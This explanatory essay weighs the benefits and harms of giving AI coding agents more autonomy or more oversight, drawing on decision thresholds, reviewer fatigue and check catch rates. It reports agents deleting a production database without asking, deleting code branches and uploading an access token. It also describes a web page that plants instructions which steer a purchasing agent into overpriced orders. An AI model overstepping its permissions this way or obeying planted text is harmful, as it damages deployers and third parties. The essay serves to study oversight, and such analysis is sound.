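# Weighing benefit against harm when an AI system is given more autonomy or more oversight

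## What is being decided when an AI system gets more freedom or more supervision?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and filling in forms. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do alone and how closely someone checks it. More freedom usually lets the agent get more done, but it also lets more go wrong. More checking prevents some damage, but it takes time and can fail without anyone noticing.

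A software team might have a coding agent that asks before every command. A developer clicks "approve" when it proposes to install a package, and again when it proposes to run the tests. Last month the team switched the prompts off as a trial, and it must now decide whether the agent may run commands without asking for another month. Many real teams have faced a similar decision. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default until August 2026. Then, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began to run with an automated check in place of the prompts.

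The team can continue on the same terms or widen them, for example by giving the agent access to the live production database that customers depend on. It can also add checks, such as a second program that screens each command, or withdraw the freedom and bring back the prompts. An *extension* is a decision to continue or widen an AI system's permissions or supervision for a further period or range of tasks. Continuing counts because the agent and its tasks change from month to month, and because a trial becomes policy if nobody ends it.

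### Permission and supervision

An AI system's freedom depends on at least two settings, its permissions and its supervision. A *permission* is what the system may do without asking anyone first. *Supervision* is any check on the system's actions by a person or another program, before, during or after the action. The two are easy to mistake for a single scale from "safe" to "free" because one change can affect both. For example, removing an approval prompt widens the permission and takes away a check.

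Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for freedom and supervision. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox determines which files the agent can change and whether its commands can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A team can let the agent write to another folder without changing the approval policy. It can also turn off all approval prompts and restrict the agent to reading files, which leaves very little to approve.

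Switching off approval prompts doesn't end supervision. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. Some users seem to replace approvals with interruptions. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they don't intervene much more.

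It also matters what is being checked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* separates the code an agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it, whose effects may never show up in the code. For example, an agent can write a flawless patch and delete someone's folder in the process. A team that keeps strict code review but drops the prompts to approve actions still supervises the patch, but may never learn that the folder was deleted.

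### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the part the user plays. They hold the model, its tools and the request fixed (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's involvement:

1. Operator: the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search queries.
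2. Collaborator: user and agent share the plan and split the tasks, and the user can take over any of them.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and works, and turns to the user for preferences and direction. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential.
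5. Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. They also separate autonomy from the reach of the agent's tools. The level of autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger, because an agent that has only a calculator and runs all day unwatched has a lot of autonomy but can do almost no damage.

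The team's agent doesn't fit neatly on the scale. When the prompts are on, the developer is an approver who gets asked about everything, even trivial things. When they are off, the developer is nearly an observer but can redirect the agent, which observers on this scale can't do.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise with every bit of control a user gives up, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They rank systems by what the model controls inside the program, from output that doesn't affect how the program runs up to writing and executing new code beyond preset constraints. A coding agent routinely writes and runs code, so only the constraints around it keep it below the top of the scale.

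Risk plausibly tends to rise with autonomy, but so do some benefits, and a decision needs to weigh both. Mitchell and colleagues accept that assistance to users is one such benefit. They also say that the balance depends on the nature of the human involvement. This condition matters a lot, because a person who clicks "approve" without reading has only nominal control.

### Harms on both sides

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports the founder's account that the agent was doing a routine task, found a mismatch in credentials, and tried to fix it by deleting the data without asking. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, although the company recovered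 its data within days. Some rental firms could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Most such damage is smaller. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster.

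Supervision also causes harm, and that harm falls on different people. In the table, the user is the person who gives the agent its work, the deployer is the organisation that runs the agent, and a third party is anyone else the agent affects.

| Harm | Where it comes from | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from unreviewed actions | Too little supervision | Deployer and third parties |
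| Delay | Waiting for approval | User |
| Lost output | Work that never gets done | Deployer, and customers who wait for it |
| Wrongly blocked work | A check stops a harmless action | User and deployer |
| Reviewer fatigue | Too many requests | User first, then whoever a missed action hurts |
| Unearned confidence | A check that looks better than it is | Deployer and third parties |

One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the point of being faster. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than under the previous default. It also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the automated mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic sells the product, however, and some of the 25%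 difference may exist because keener developers are more likely to switch the mode on.

Automated checks also block a little harmless work. Anthropic's checks blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. All but 720 stayed within the sandbox, and under manual approval each of those 720 would have interrupted a person. The automated reviewer rejected seven. The agent found a safer approach in four of those cases and stopped to ask in the other three.

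The harm from fatigue is harder to estimate. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably fine, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But among practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second guard's reviewer is approving requests without thinking, and a dangerous command gets through. In Turan's simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to a reviewer who stays reliable for 25 requests, and 42% got through when only 64% of actions were sent. Turan assumed the rate at which the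 reviewer tires and did not measure it on people, so the simulation shows that more checking can backfire, but not how often it does.

Tired users also remove the checks. Trębacz and colleagues describe people who switch to full access, or who write a rule that allows every command beginning with "python", and such a command can run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader could not have made an informed choice.

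Approval logs create unearned confidence because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer thought about it. A manager who sees a column of approvals may then give the agent access it wouldn't have received if everyone knew that reviewers weren't reading the prompts.

The people who decide also don't feel all of these harms equally. A developer notices the delay every few minutes, but the driver at the rental counter had no prompt to click and no say in the settings. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make a similar point about the colleague whose work an agent overwrites and the passenger whose booking it cancels. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agent systems they reviewed, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, 2 showed a means of recovery, and 1 showed a way for affected people to challenge an action. Undisclosed arrangements may well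 be better. Still, a team that counts only the harms it bears itself will tend to give an agent too much freedom, which is one reason to limit some harms whatever the expected benefit.

### Compared with what?

The *expected value* of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $500. The *net value* of an extension is its expected benefit minus its expected harm and cost, relative to a comparison case. With B for expected benefit, H for expected harm and C for cost:

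net value = (B − H − C) with the extension − (B − H − C) in the comparison case

The *comparison case* is what would happen without the extension, with supervision as it works in practice rather than as designed. For the team, that means the same developers going back to the same prompts on a busy afternoon with a deadline.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the agent attempts two dangerous commands a month, that each would cost $5,000, and that answering prompts takes $4,000 of developers' time. Running unasked saves the $4,000 and gives up whatever harm the prompts were preventing:

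- If reviewers stop every dangerous command: $4,000 − $10,000 = −$6,000.
- If reviewers stop 14% of them: $4,000 − $1,400 = +$2,600.

The agent is the same in both lines. The answer changes because the first line wrongly assumes the reviewers are perfect. The 14% figure is close to what paid testers managed in an experiment by Anthropic. With these numbers, the break-even point is a 40% stop rate.

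In a 1969 essay, the economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for the mistake of judging a real arrangement against an ideal one when the actual choice is between real arrangements (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021).

The opposite mistake is to assume that nobody ever reads a prompt. Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 taken from real sessions. The company wrote that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against", since the check is a big improvement for someone who had turned all checks off but arguably a step back for someone who reads every command with care. Even if letting the system run without asking has a positive net value, it may not be the team's best option. An automated check might keep most of the time savings and prevent more of the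 damage, in which case the team should choose it.

The sum above also treats its ingredients as if they had nothing to do with one another. Four kinds of dependence can upset a decision that rests on it:

- Benefit and harm can go together in the same case, as when the hardest tasks are both the ones where the agent saves most time and the ones where it breaks things.
- The outcome with the extension can be tied to the outcome without it, since some of the tasks that an unsupervised agent ruins would have gone wrong anyway and others would have been fine.
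- One check can fail when another does, so that a command obscure enough to fool the automated reviewer also fools the tired human behind it.
- Failures can strike many copies at once, because thousands of teams run the same model and a flaw in it is a flaw in all of their agents.

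## When should an action be allowed, checked or forbidden?

An agent running for a month without prompts proposes thousands of commands, so it helps to work out the right choice for one command first. The team can let the command run, send it through a check, or refuse it. The best choice depends on how likely the command is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, and how good the check is.

### Acting on a guess

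The basic calculation for deciding whether a system should act dates from 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut. This Microsoft Research program read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. The calculation determines how high that probability must be.

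Four things can happen, because the user either wants the appointment or doesn't, and the program either acts or waits. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is. Here are some invented ones:

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Program waits | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Call p the probability that the user wants the appointment. Then:

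value of acting = 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p)

value of waiting = 0.6p + 0.8(1 − p)

Both are straight lines in p. If the user certainly doesn't want the appointment, waiting wins by 0.8 to 0.2, and if the user certainly does, acting wins by 1.0 to 0.6. The lines cross at p = 0.6. Horvitz calls this crossing point p*, and the program should act above it and wait below it. In general, measuring both quantities against waiting:

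p* = loss from acting when unwanted ÷ (loss from acting when unwanted + gain from acting when wanted)

With the numbers in the table, that is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4).

The threshold p* changes with the situation, even when the guess stays the same. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying, and lowering its utility from 0.2 to 0 raises p* to 0.67. If the user is in a hurry, having to open the calendar by hand is worse, and reducing that utility from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers p* to 0.43.

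Horvitz then adds a third option, asking the user. Asking is usually a bit worse than acting when the user wants the appointment, and a lot better when the user doesn't. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The program should then wait when p is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If questions are irritating enough, the middle range disappears. With utilities of 0.75 and 0.5, for example, asking is never the best choice. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, show that the same method works for any number of options. Each option has its own line, the best option at any p is the one whose line is highest there, and an option whose line is never highest can be dropped.

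LookOut also let users skip the utilities and enter the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that these thresholds still imply a set of utilities. This is relevant when someone objects to putting a number on harm, because a team that lets a command run whenever its estimated risk is below 1% implicitly treats the harm as 99 times as large as the benefit.

### A check that can fail

LookOut's users know whether they want an appointment, so LookOut can find out by asking them. A developer shown a long shell command may not know whether it is dangerous, and may not even read it. We therefore need two rates to describe how well a check on an agent's actions works. The *catch rate* s is the share of harmful actions that the check stops, and the *false-block rate* f is the share of harmless actions that it stops.

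Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, B the benefit of a harmless action, L the loss from a harmful one, and c the cost of one review. A refused or blocked action is worth zero.

unreviewed value = (1 − p)B − pL

reviewed value = (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)L − c

Review prevents an expected psL of harm. It costs c, plus (1 − p)fB in harmless work that the check blocks by mistake. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p, review pays when

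p > (fB + c) ÷ (sL + fB)

If p is high enough, even the reviewed action has a negative value, and the team should refuse it outright. That happens when

p > ((1 − f)B − c) ÷ ((1 − s)L + (1 − f)B)

Suppose a harmless command is worth $20, a harmful one costs $5,000, a review costs $1, and the check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless commands. If the check catches 13.6% of harmful commands, the rate paid testers achieved in Anthropic's experiment, the team should allow a command when its probability of harm, p, is below about 0.21%, review it when p is between about 0.21% and 0.43%, and forbid it when p is higher. If the check catches 90%, review is the best choice when p is between about 0.03% and 3.6%.

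The table shows the expected value of one command at four levels of risk. Refusing is worth $0 in every row.

| Chance of harm | Run unreviewed | Weak check (13.6%) | Strong check (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $19.50 | $18.17 | $18.55 |
| 0.3% | $4.94 | $5.58 | $17.04 |
| 1% | −$30.20 | −$24.80 | $13.40 |
| 5% | −$231.00 | −$198.38 | −$7.38 |

In the top row, the command is so safe that even the strong check is worth less than a dollar. In the bottom row, the command isn't worth running, even with the strong check. In the 1% row, the team should forbid the command if it has only the weak check, but with the strong check it should allow the command and gain $13 each time it runs.

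A better check therefore lets a team safely permit more actions. Without a check, the team can run commands with a risk of up to 0.40%. The weak check raises that limit only to 0.43%, while the strong check raises it to 3.6%, nine times the limit without a check. Oversight does restrict autonomy for very safe actions, but a team that wants its agent to do more has a good reason to spend money on a better check.

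The strong check also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in estimating p. Nobody can confidently tell whether a command has a 0.2% or 0.4% chance of doing harm, and with the weak check, review makes sense only over a range about that wide. With the strong check, the top of the range is more than a hundred times the bottom, so a rough estimate of p will usually lead to the right choice.

With these figures, a check that catches less than about 7% of harmful commands isn't worth running at any level of risk. Whenever p is high enough that checking a command is better than allowing it unchecked, p is also high enough to forbid the command. The team would do better to drop such a check and sort commands into "allowed" and "forbidden".

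The thresholds also depend heavily on L. If the agent is editing a scratch folder and a mistake costs $50 to repair, the team should leave the command unreviewed until p reaches 19%, even with the weak check's figures. Tang and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold on one probability isn't guaranteed to be right when other things about the action vary. So the team needs at least separate thresholds for actions it can undo and actions it can't, rather than a single cut-off for every command.

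Two of the simplifications matter in practice. A blocked action isn't always worth zero, because the agent may find another way, as Codex did after most of the rejections in OpenAI's snapshot. False blocks may therefore reduce value by less than fB. And refusing is worth zero only if nobody does the job afterwards. If a developer does it by hand, B and L should both be measured relative to the developer's results, which can also include harm such as a deleted database.

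### Putting the threshold outside the model

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a gate of this kind for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The operator sets a penalty for each mistake. Derner's table assigns 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one, 1 to asking about a clear one, and 2 to asking about an unsafe one, since a person who insists may talk the robot into it. The thresholds follow by the same algebra as Horvitz's. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95%), refuse below 40%, and ask in between.

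Derner fitted the gate on household instructions, then left it unchanged and tested it on written instructions using three small language models. On new household instructions, the gate's average loss per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included asking the model what to do. In two kinds of robot work that the gate had not been fitted on, its loss was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of around 2%. The gate needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one.

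On household instructions, the gate did better every time than a prompt that told the model the penalties for mistakes. Derner also cites earlier experiments in which stating the penalties hardly changed how often a model declined to answer, or changed it in the right direction but by far too little. So a team shouldn't expect the right behaviour from writing "deleting production data would cost us $5,000" in the agent's instructions. It's safer to have the model estimate the risk and let ordinary code apply the threshold.

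The estimate has to be fine-grained enough for the threshold. A common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and count the votes, and often all ten agree. If instructions with ten out of ten votes for "clear" are in fact clear 93% of the time, even the most confident answer falls short of the required 95%, and the robot never does anything. Something like this happened in Derner's tests, where a gate based on votes alone never carried out a clear instruction for two of the six model set-ups. Derner fixed it by adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. The problem is likely to be worse for the coding team, whose thresholds are fractions of a percent.

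### When is a question worth asking?

Sometimes the agent doesn't know what the user meant. The standard measure of a question's worth in decision theory is its *value of information*, which is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. If this outweighs the burden of asking, the agent should ask the user.

Suppose an agent is 80% sure which of two folders the user wants deleted. Deleting the right one is worth $20, deleting the wrong one costs $100, and doing nothing is worth $0. Acting on the best guess is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −$4, so if the agent can't ask the user, it should do nothing. If it can ask, it will delete the right folder and gain $20, so asking is worth $20. If the agent were 99% sure, acting at once would be worth $18.80 and asking would add only $1.20. If it were 80% sure but a wrong deletion cost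 just $5, asking would add $5. A rule based on confidence alone would treat the two 80% cases the same. Asking is worth nothing if the answer couldn't change what the agent does next, however uncertain the agent is.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation themselves. The model lists what the user might mean and assigns a probability to each possibility. For each candidate question, it lists the possible answers, updates its probabilities for each answer, and estimates how much its final choice would improve. It asks the best question if the gain exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise acts.

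The researchers tested the value-of-information method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The models identified an animal from 100 possibilities for 1 point, diagnosed one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient chats for 10 points, predicted which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and shopped online from requests with the details removed. The competing methods asked a fixed number of questions, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a set threshold, and the researchers tuned these settings by hand for each task and penalty for asking. The value-of-information method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions.

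The largest gain was 1.36 points, with Gemini on a mix of animals and diseases at a penalty of 0.05 per question (5.01 against 3.65). At higher penalties on the same game, the method did worse than the alternatives. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, while the best rival scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 for never asking. If the model's estimates were accurate, the method couldn't do worse on average than never asking, because not asking is always one of its options. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the diseases carried the high stakes.

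Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) got good results from a similar method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. On simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's unstated preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specially to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When they let the simulated user correct wrong answers in a question-answering task, the method asked less and relied on the corrections. This makes sense because a mistake that someone can fix in one sentence isn't worth much effort to prevent. The same reasoning supports more checking before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a database. Their method looks only one step ahead, and they haven't tested it with real users.

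A cruder approach is to cap the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models an *interruption budget* of one, two or three optional questions per task, in three kinds of customer service and online shopping. They scored both task success and the burden on the user. Each question added one unit of burden, plus up to one more each for being hard to read and not being worth asking.

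The caps cut this burden by 73%, 52% and 36%, and the models kept 86–94% of their reward. But the models earned much of their reward without asking anything. Of the reward that questions added, the caps preserved 49%, 71% and 80%. Zhang and colleagues put the break-even at about two reward points (out of 100) per unit of burden. Users who would give up more than that to avoid a unit of burden are better off with a cap, and the others are better off letting the agent ask freely.

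Zhang and colleagues also tried a value-of-information gate, which left users with slightly more burden than no limit at all. In a follow-up with three GPT models, they added the same caps to the gate so that it asked as often as agents with only a cap. The gate earned 4.6 points less reward than those agents at equal burden, and a language-model judge rated its questions 8.8 points less valuable.

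This result is only limited evidence against the theory, because the gate was Zhang and colleagues' own adaptation and left out the main ingredient, the consequences of a misunderstanding. The gate allowed a question if the answer would probably reduce the model's uncertainty about what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it measures uncertainty and not predicted reward, that the follow-up covers three models and one threshold, and that they didn't test the original method in its original setting. They also used simulated users. Among the questions that the gate approved, its estimate of a question's worth had no correlation with the judge's rating.

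The comparison mostly shows that a bad estimate of a question's value is worse than no estimate. A cap on the number of questions doesn't need an estimate, so it is a reasonable default for questions about preferences and details. It is a poor way to handle dangerous actions, because the system could reach the cap before it needs to ask about the production database. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the task's own rules require, and a team with a cap should also exempt confirmations for any action it has decided to check.

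### Review costs more when the reviewer is busy

The calculations so far assign a fixed value to a reviewer's attention, but in practice one developer may supervise several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment and wait for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

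Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately can be optimal here, because answering one question delays all the others. They also find that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. Across 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delay each other cut total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always right, but a tired reviewer may make mistakes.

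A queue raises c, the team's cost of a review. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives a threshold like the one above, in which checking a draft is worthwhile only if its chance of error is high enough, and the threshold rises as the queue gets longer. Suppose that delays to other work raise the cost of a review from $1 to $5. The strong check is then worth using only above a risk of 0.12%, up from 0.03%, and the team should forbid commands with a risk above 2.8%, down from 3.6%. The weak check is no longer worth using, because a $5 check must catch at least 27% of harmful commands to be useful at any level of risk. So overloading reviewers shrinks the range of actions a team can safely permit, even if their catch rate stays the same, and shrinks it further if they tire and catch less.

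### What share of actions should go unreviewed?

Some teams choose a share of actions to review instead of deciding command by command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) offers a simple formula for that share and motivates it with an example. A purchasing agent is allowed to order supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A supplier plants text on its web page telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

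Let a be the share of actions left unreviewed, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. (In the earlier notation, h is pL.) The number β measures how much worse errors get when they build on other unreviewed errors. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of reviewing and the second is the harm from not reviewing. To find the cheapest share, set the slope to zero: −c + h + 2βha = 0, which gives

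a* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

With β = 1.5 and h at 0.3 of the review cost, a* is 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78, so the team should review about a fifth of actions. With h at 0.8 of the review cost, a* is 0.2 ÷ 2.4 = 0.08, so the team should review nearly everything. Both figures match the book's, although the book calls the harm in the first case "a third" of the review cost, and exactly a third would give 0.67. If h is above c, the formula gives a negative number and the team should review every action.

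Partial review is best only over a narrow range of h. With β = 1.5, the best policy goes from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything as h rises from a quarter of the review cost to the full review cost, a factor of four. The harm from different commands varies by factors of thousands, so most kinds of command will fall outside this range.

Within the band, reviewing exactly the ideal share of actions is only slightly better than choosing the better of the two extremes, reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. At h = 0.3c, the loss per action is 0.73c with the ideal share and 0.75c with no review. Choosing the wrong extreme can be much worse. At h = 0.8c, reviewing everything raises the loss only 1% above the ideal, but reviewing nothing doubles it.

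Darapaneni and colleagues call the formula a conceptual model and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. β is the hardest of them, since measuring it would mean letting errors pile up in a real deployment and counting the damage. They also assume that review catches everything and never blocks good work. Neither is close to true, but both are easy to repair. If a reviewed action still causes the harm that the check misses, and costs fB in wrongly blocked work, then for rare harms the best share becomes

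a* = (c + fB − sh) ÷ (2βh)

Using the earlier figures, with fB = 0.4c, and capping the share at 1:

| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Perfect check | Strong check (90%) | Weak check (13.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3c | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8c | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

A team using the perfect-check formula would review 92% of the more harmful actions, but a team with the weak check should review only 46%. The actions are just as dangerous in both cases, but the weak check prevents too little harm to justify reviewing more of them.

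Leaving out refusal is a more serious gap. Every action in this model runs unless someone catches it, so the only remedy for a dangerous one is review. The command with a 1% chance of causing $5,000 of harm has an expected harm of $50, and a review costs $1, so under the formula, the team would review it every time. With the weak check, the team would still lose about $25 on average each time, so it should forbid the command instead.

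The formula also treats all the actions in a batch as equally risky, but a team would review the riskiest and let the rest through. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting a separate unreviewed share for each class of action, with zero autonomy where the law requires a human decision. If the classes are made narrow enough, this becomes the threshold for a single action, and the share left unreviewed is the proportion of actions that fall below it.

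Reviewing a set share of outputs makes sense when the team has a quality target for the whole batch. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calculates how much review such a target requires when reviewers miss some errors. Suppose the agent gets 55% of its outputs right, the target is 80%, and reviewers catch and fix 65% of the errors in the outputs they review. Reviewing everything would fix 65% of the 45% that are wrong, a gain of about 29 percentage points. The team needs 25 points, so it has to review about 85% of outputs. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, reviewing everything would add 22.5 points, and the team would miss its target.

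Every calculation here needs an estimate of p, how often the agent goes wrong. Azevedo also describes how review can make that rate look too low. If an agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work will greatly overestimate the agent and may decide that it no longer needs reviewing. The team should estimate p from what the agent proposed, before anyone corrected it.

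## How are benefit and harm events put into one model?

A single task can do both good and harm, as when an agent fixes a bug but deletes a colleague's folder. To weigh the two, the team first has to define the good and bad outcomes it will count. The good ones, such as a finished task, are *benefit events*, and the bad ones, such as a deleted database, are *harm events*.

Suppose a task has a 60% chance of a benefit event worth $100 and a 2% chance of a harm event that costs $1,000. These figures leave open how often both happen in the same task. Call that chance x. It is 0 if harm only ever strikes unfinished tasks, and 0.02 if it only ever strikes finished ones. Every other entry in the table follows from x:

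| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | x | 0.60 − x | 0.60 |
| No benefit | 0.02 − x | 0.38 + x | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

The four entries inside the totals are the *joint distribution*, the probability of each combination of the two outcomes. If the events are independent, x is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

If the values simply add, a task with both events is worth 100 − 1,000 = −$900. Taking the comparison case to be worth nothing, the net value is

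−900x + 100(0.60 − x) − 1,000(0.02 − x) = 60 − 20 = $40

The terms in x cancel, and they do so whatever the numbers are. If p is the chance of a benefit worth B, and q is the chance of a harm costing L, then

(B − L)x + B(p − x) − L(q − x) = pB − qL

This is convenient because a team that only wants the average can count finished tasks in one set of records and incidents in another, without having to match the two sets.

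### When the values don't add

Sometimes the harm also destroys the benefit, as when the agent finishes a report and then deletes the folder that contains it. A task with both events is then worth −$1,000 instead of −$900, and the mean net value becomes 40 − 100x. Since x is at most 0.02, it lies between $38 and $40. In general, the mean net value falls by Bx, which can't exceed qB, the chance of harm times the benefit.

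This correction is small for rare harms but matters more when harm is common and cheap. If the harm costs $100 and happens 30% of the time, the net value is $30 when the values add, but it could be as low as zero when harm eliminates the benefit.

The bound also assumes that only the benefit can be lost, but finished work can make a harm much worse. For example, a security hole in a new feature exposes every customer who uses the feature, but only if the agent ships it. If the combination of finished work and harm costs an extra $10,000, the mean falls by up to $200, five times the original net value. The team should therefore look for combinations that are far worse than the sum of their parts before adding up separate averages.

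Designers of drug trials have a similar choice. *A Bayesian quasi-likelihood design for identifying the minimum effective dose* gives a simple score, the rate at which a dose works minus w times the rate at which it is toxic, which needs only the separate rates. The more general approach scores every combination of outcomes in a patient, but this takes more work. *A narrative review of adaptive Phase I/II clinical trial designs* describes a design with four grades of efficacy and four of toxicity, for which the researchers had to set 16 scores in advance.

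Even when the values of benefits and harms can be added, their joint distribution (how often the same person experiences both) can matter. Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, imagine 100 patients, of whom 50 benefit from a treatment and 50 suffer an equally important harm. If these are the same 50 people, nobody has a net benefit, and they call the treatment worthless. If they are different people, they call it good, "if one can find the right patients".

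The average is zero both times. The difference is that in the second case there is something to gain from selection. A team whose agent helps with half its tasks and damages the other half should try to tell the two halves apart before it gives up on the agent. (How each task would have gone without the extension is a separate question, which this table can't answer.)

### When harm ends the run

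An agent that works for hours or weeks produces benefit gradually, and a serious harm usually stops it. Suppose benefit accrues at rate b until a harm event ends the run and costs L. The *hazard* h is the chance of harm per unit of time, among runs that haven't had one yet. If the hazard is constant, a run has a chance e^(−ht) of reaching time t unharmed. Over a period T, the expected benefit is (b/h)(1 − e^(−hT)) and the chance of harm is 1 − e^(−hT), so

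value = (b/h − L)(1 − e^(−hT))

The second bracket is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether b exceeds hL. The length of the run affects only the size of the team's gain or loss.

Suppose the agent produces $20 of value an hour, and a harm costs $5,000 and occurs once every 500 hours on average. Then hL is $10 an hour, and a 160-hour month is worth about $1,370. If harm occurs every 200 hours on average, hL rises to $25 an hour and the month loses about $550. The test is the same if the team repairs the damage and restarts the agent, because each hour is then worth b − hL.

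Some agents deliver nothing until they finish. If runs finish at rate r and a finished task is worth B, then finishing and harm are in a race, and whichever comes first ends the run. The value is

(rB − hL) ÷ (r + h) × (1 − e^(−(r + h)T))

and the test is whether rB exceeds hL.

If the hazard rises over time, the length of the run matters. A long-running agent may build on its own earlier mistakes or lose track of its instructions, making the tenth hour more dangerous than the first. Running a moment longer is worthwhile only while b is greater than h(t)L, so the team should stop the agent when the hazard reaches b/L. With the figures above, b/L is 0.004 an hour. If the hazard starts at zero and grows by 0.0005 an hour for each hour the agent runs, the team should stop it after eight hours. An eight-hour run is worth about $80, compared with about $3 for a sixteen-hour run.

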